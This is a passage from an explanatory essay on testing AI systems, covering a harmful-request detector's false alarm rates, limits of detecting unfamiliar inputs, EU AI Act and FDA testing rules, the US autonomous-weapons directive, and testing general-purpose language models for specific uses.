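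The researchers set the cutoff so that the detector caught 95% of harmful texts. On OffensEval, a collection of offensive posts, it wrongly flagged 2.0% of harmless requests, compared with 75.2% for the best competing method. If 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, both methods catch 95 of them, but the new detector raises about 200 false alarms and the other method raises about 7,400, which is too many for people to check.

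The comparison may be too favorable because the harmless requests in the test came from the same three collections used to build the detector, while the offensive posts came from Twitter. A detector could separate them partly by telling instructions from tweets, but real users write harmless messages in every style. The detector did well in other tests, including one with harmless requests that other filters tend to refuse, and its results were steady across more than 14 languages. However, the detector that Feng and colleagues tested on conversations flagged nearly all harmless ones in Swahili, so a low false alarm rate in one study may not carry over to another.

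A system can also handle an unusual input correctly and fail on an ordinary one. When the right answer to an input changes, as with an order for a "coke" in another city, a detector of unusual inputs has nothing to find because the input is the same. In the flood that led to Waymo's recall, the car detected the water but still drove into it.

Some detectors rate unfamiliar inputs as more typical than familiar ones. In 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues trained networks to estimate how likely a picture was to belong with the photographs of animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10. The networks gave higher estimates to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10's test pictures. House-number photographs are smoother and simpler, and such pictures can get high estimates even if the training data contains nothing like them.

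A detector that flags only 5% of familiar inputs accepts the other 95%, so however well it is designed, it will also accept any new kind of input that looks like those. Fang, Li and colleagues proved in 2022 that no method can learn to detect every possible kind of unfamiliar input, and that perfect detection is impossible when the familiar and unfamiliar kinds overlap. They also found conditions under which detection can be learned, such as when the possible kinds of new input are limited and separate from the old ones. A detector may therefore still work well in a particular hospital, but its developers have to test it there with examples of the unfamiliar inputs they are worried about.

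### What the law requires in Europe

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these steps compulsory for high-risk systems, such as programs that screen job applicants or control the safety of a medical device. According to the European Commission's *Article 9*, providers must test such a system before they sell it or put it into use, using measures and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose and that they defined beforehand. The testing may include tests in real-world conditions. The Act also requires test data to reflect the places and settings where people will use the system, so testing a program meant for older men on students would not comply.

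The EU Artificial Intelligence Act sets no minimum score. Its Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout a system's life, and providers must declare the accuracy in the instructions. A single minimum would make little sense for products as different as exam graders and surgical tools. But the provider chooses the measure and the threshold, so a weak system can pass an easy test. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions. The technical standards meant to supply the missing detail are late.

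Partly because of that delay, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by those dates have to comply only if their designs change significantly, although those meant for public authorities have until August 2030. An employer could therefore keep using a hiring program from 2026 for years without these tests, even if its applicants changed a great deal, as long as the program's design stayed largely the same.

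Providers of high-risk systems will also have to monitor them after selling them. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains that the Commission no longer has to impose a binding template for the monitoring plan. It must instead publish guidance with a template by September 2, 2027, three months before the first duties begin.

### Medical updates and weapons in the United States

US rules for medical devices address updates more directly. A manufacturer normally has to ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This works better for a pacemaker than for a program that its maker retrains every few months. In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve a plan for future changes together with the device, and the agency published its final guidance on such plans for AI two years later.

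In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make and their risks. It also explains how it will collect data, retrain the program and test each new version, and what results a version must achieve before release. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can release updates that follow it without a new application, as long as the intended use stays the same. The plan sets the test before anyone knows the result, but this works only if the test is good and uses fresh cases for each update.

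Neither system of rules covers weapons. The U.S. Department of Defense's main policy on them is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It applies to weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves, and to those that attack only targets a person has chosen. Both kinds must undergo realistic tests that include "adaptive adversaries", meaning enemies who change their behavior to defeat the weapon. After a change to the system, testers must check that critical safety features still work. The military must also monitor whether changes in the system or its surroundings call for more tests.

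Most weapons that select their own targets also need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use. The officials must review a weapon again if its algorithms, targets or surroundings later differ substantially from what they approved. A move like the one from the first Air Force sensor to the second could therefore require a new review. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but the waiver does not cover the testing requirements. The directive calls for "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as intended but, like the AI Act, sets no pass mark.

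These rules may soon change. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered a rapid update of the directive. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary about the risks and asked what would protect soldiers and allies if a new version shortened testing. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a bill that would instead write the review process into law, specify criteria for testing, and create a central record of failures and near misses.

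### Little evidence of compliance

It is hard to find out how well organizations follow these rules. Europe has no record yet because the duties have not begun. In the United States, the FDA publishes summaries of the devices it authorizes, but Wu and colleagues found in 2021 that the public documents for 93 of 130 AI devices did not report testing at more than one site. The manufacturers may have done such tests without publishing them, but a hospital cannot tell from these documents how the device performs in unfamiliar hospitals.

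The Pentagon publishes even less about its tests, and the offices responsible for them are short of staff and money. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports that the office in charge of responsible AI had filled only 3 of its 10 positions by February 2026, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Arms Control Association says that the latest budget request would cut funding by two-thirds for the office that oversees realistic weapons tests. This doesn't show that the military has used an untested weapon, but a requirement for rigorous testing does little unless there are enough people to run the tests and check the results.

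### Testing a model with no single purpose

All these steps assume that someone can say what a system is for. A general-purpose language model may draft contracts and explain blood tests, and its maker cannot list everything people will ask of it. The maker may also update the model every few weeks. Critics therefore argue that a fixed test is out of date by the time anyone publishes the result. The U.S. Department of Defense's testing office takes a similar view of AI in general. Its *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* calls fixed configurations for testing "a thing of the past" and recommends repeated tests that continue after a system enters service, though the office has not yet approved a formal policy for this.

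People who use a model usually have a particular purpose, and they can test the model for that purpose. A hospital may not be able to test a chatbot on everything, but it can have the chatbot summarize a few hundred of the hospital's own discharge letters and ask doctors to check the summaries. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a study of military testing by the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that technical measures of a system's performance may not match how well it performs in operation, which is a reason to test it for its specific use. The AI Act partly follows this approach, since a company that adapts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use takes on the duties of a provider, including the duty to test it.

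This moves the testing to organizations that may have little expertise in it. A large office might use the same model for forty tasks and have to limit full tests to the riskiest ones. Staff will also start using the model for tasks that weren't tested. A hospital employee who trusts a chatbot's summaries may start asking it about drug doses. The hospital can block such requests or check a sample of what people ask, but a test of summaries gives it no evidence about whether the chatbot's answers on doses are correct.

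A test can keep the same procedure while its cases change. A testing group can write new questions every few months by the same rules and keep them hidden until testing is finished. An old, public set of questions is still useful, because a sudden drop in scores on it shows that an update has broken something. Neither kind of test helps much if a supplier changes the model without telling anyone. A hospital that has tested one version should therefore ask the supplier to keep that version available until the hospital has tested the next one.
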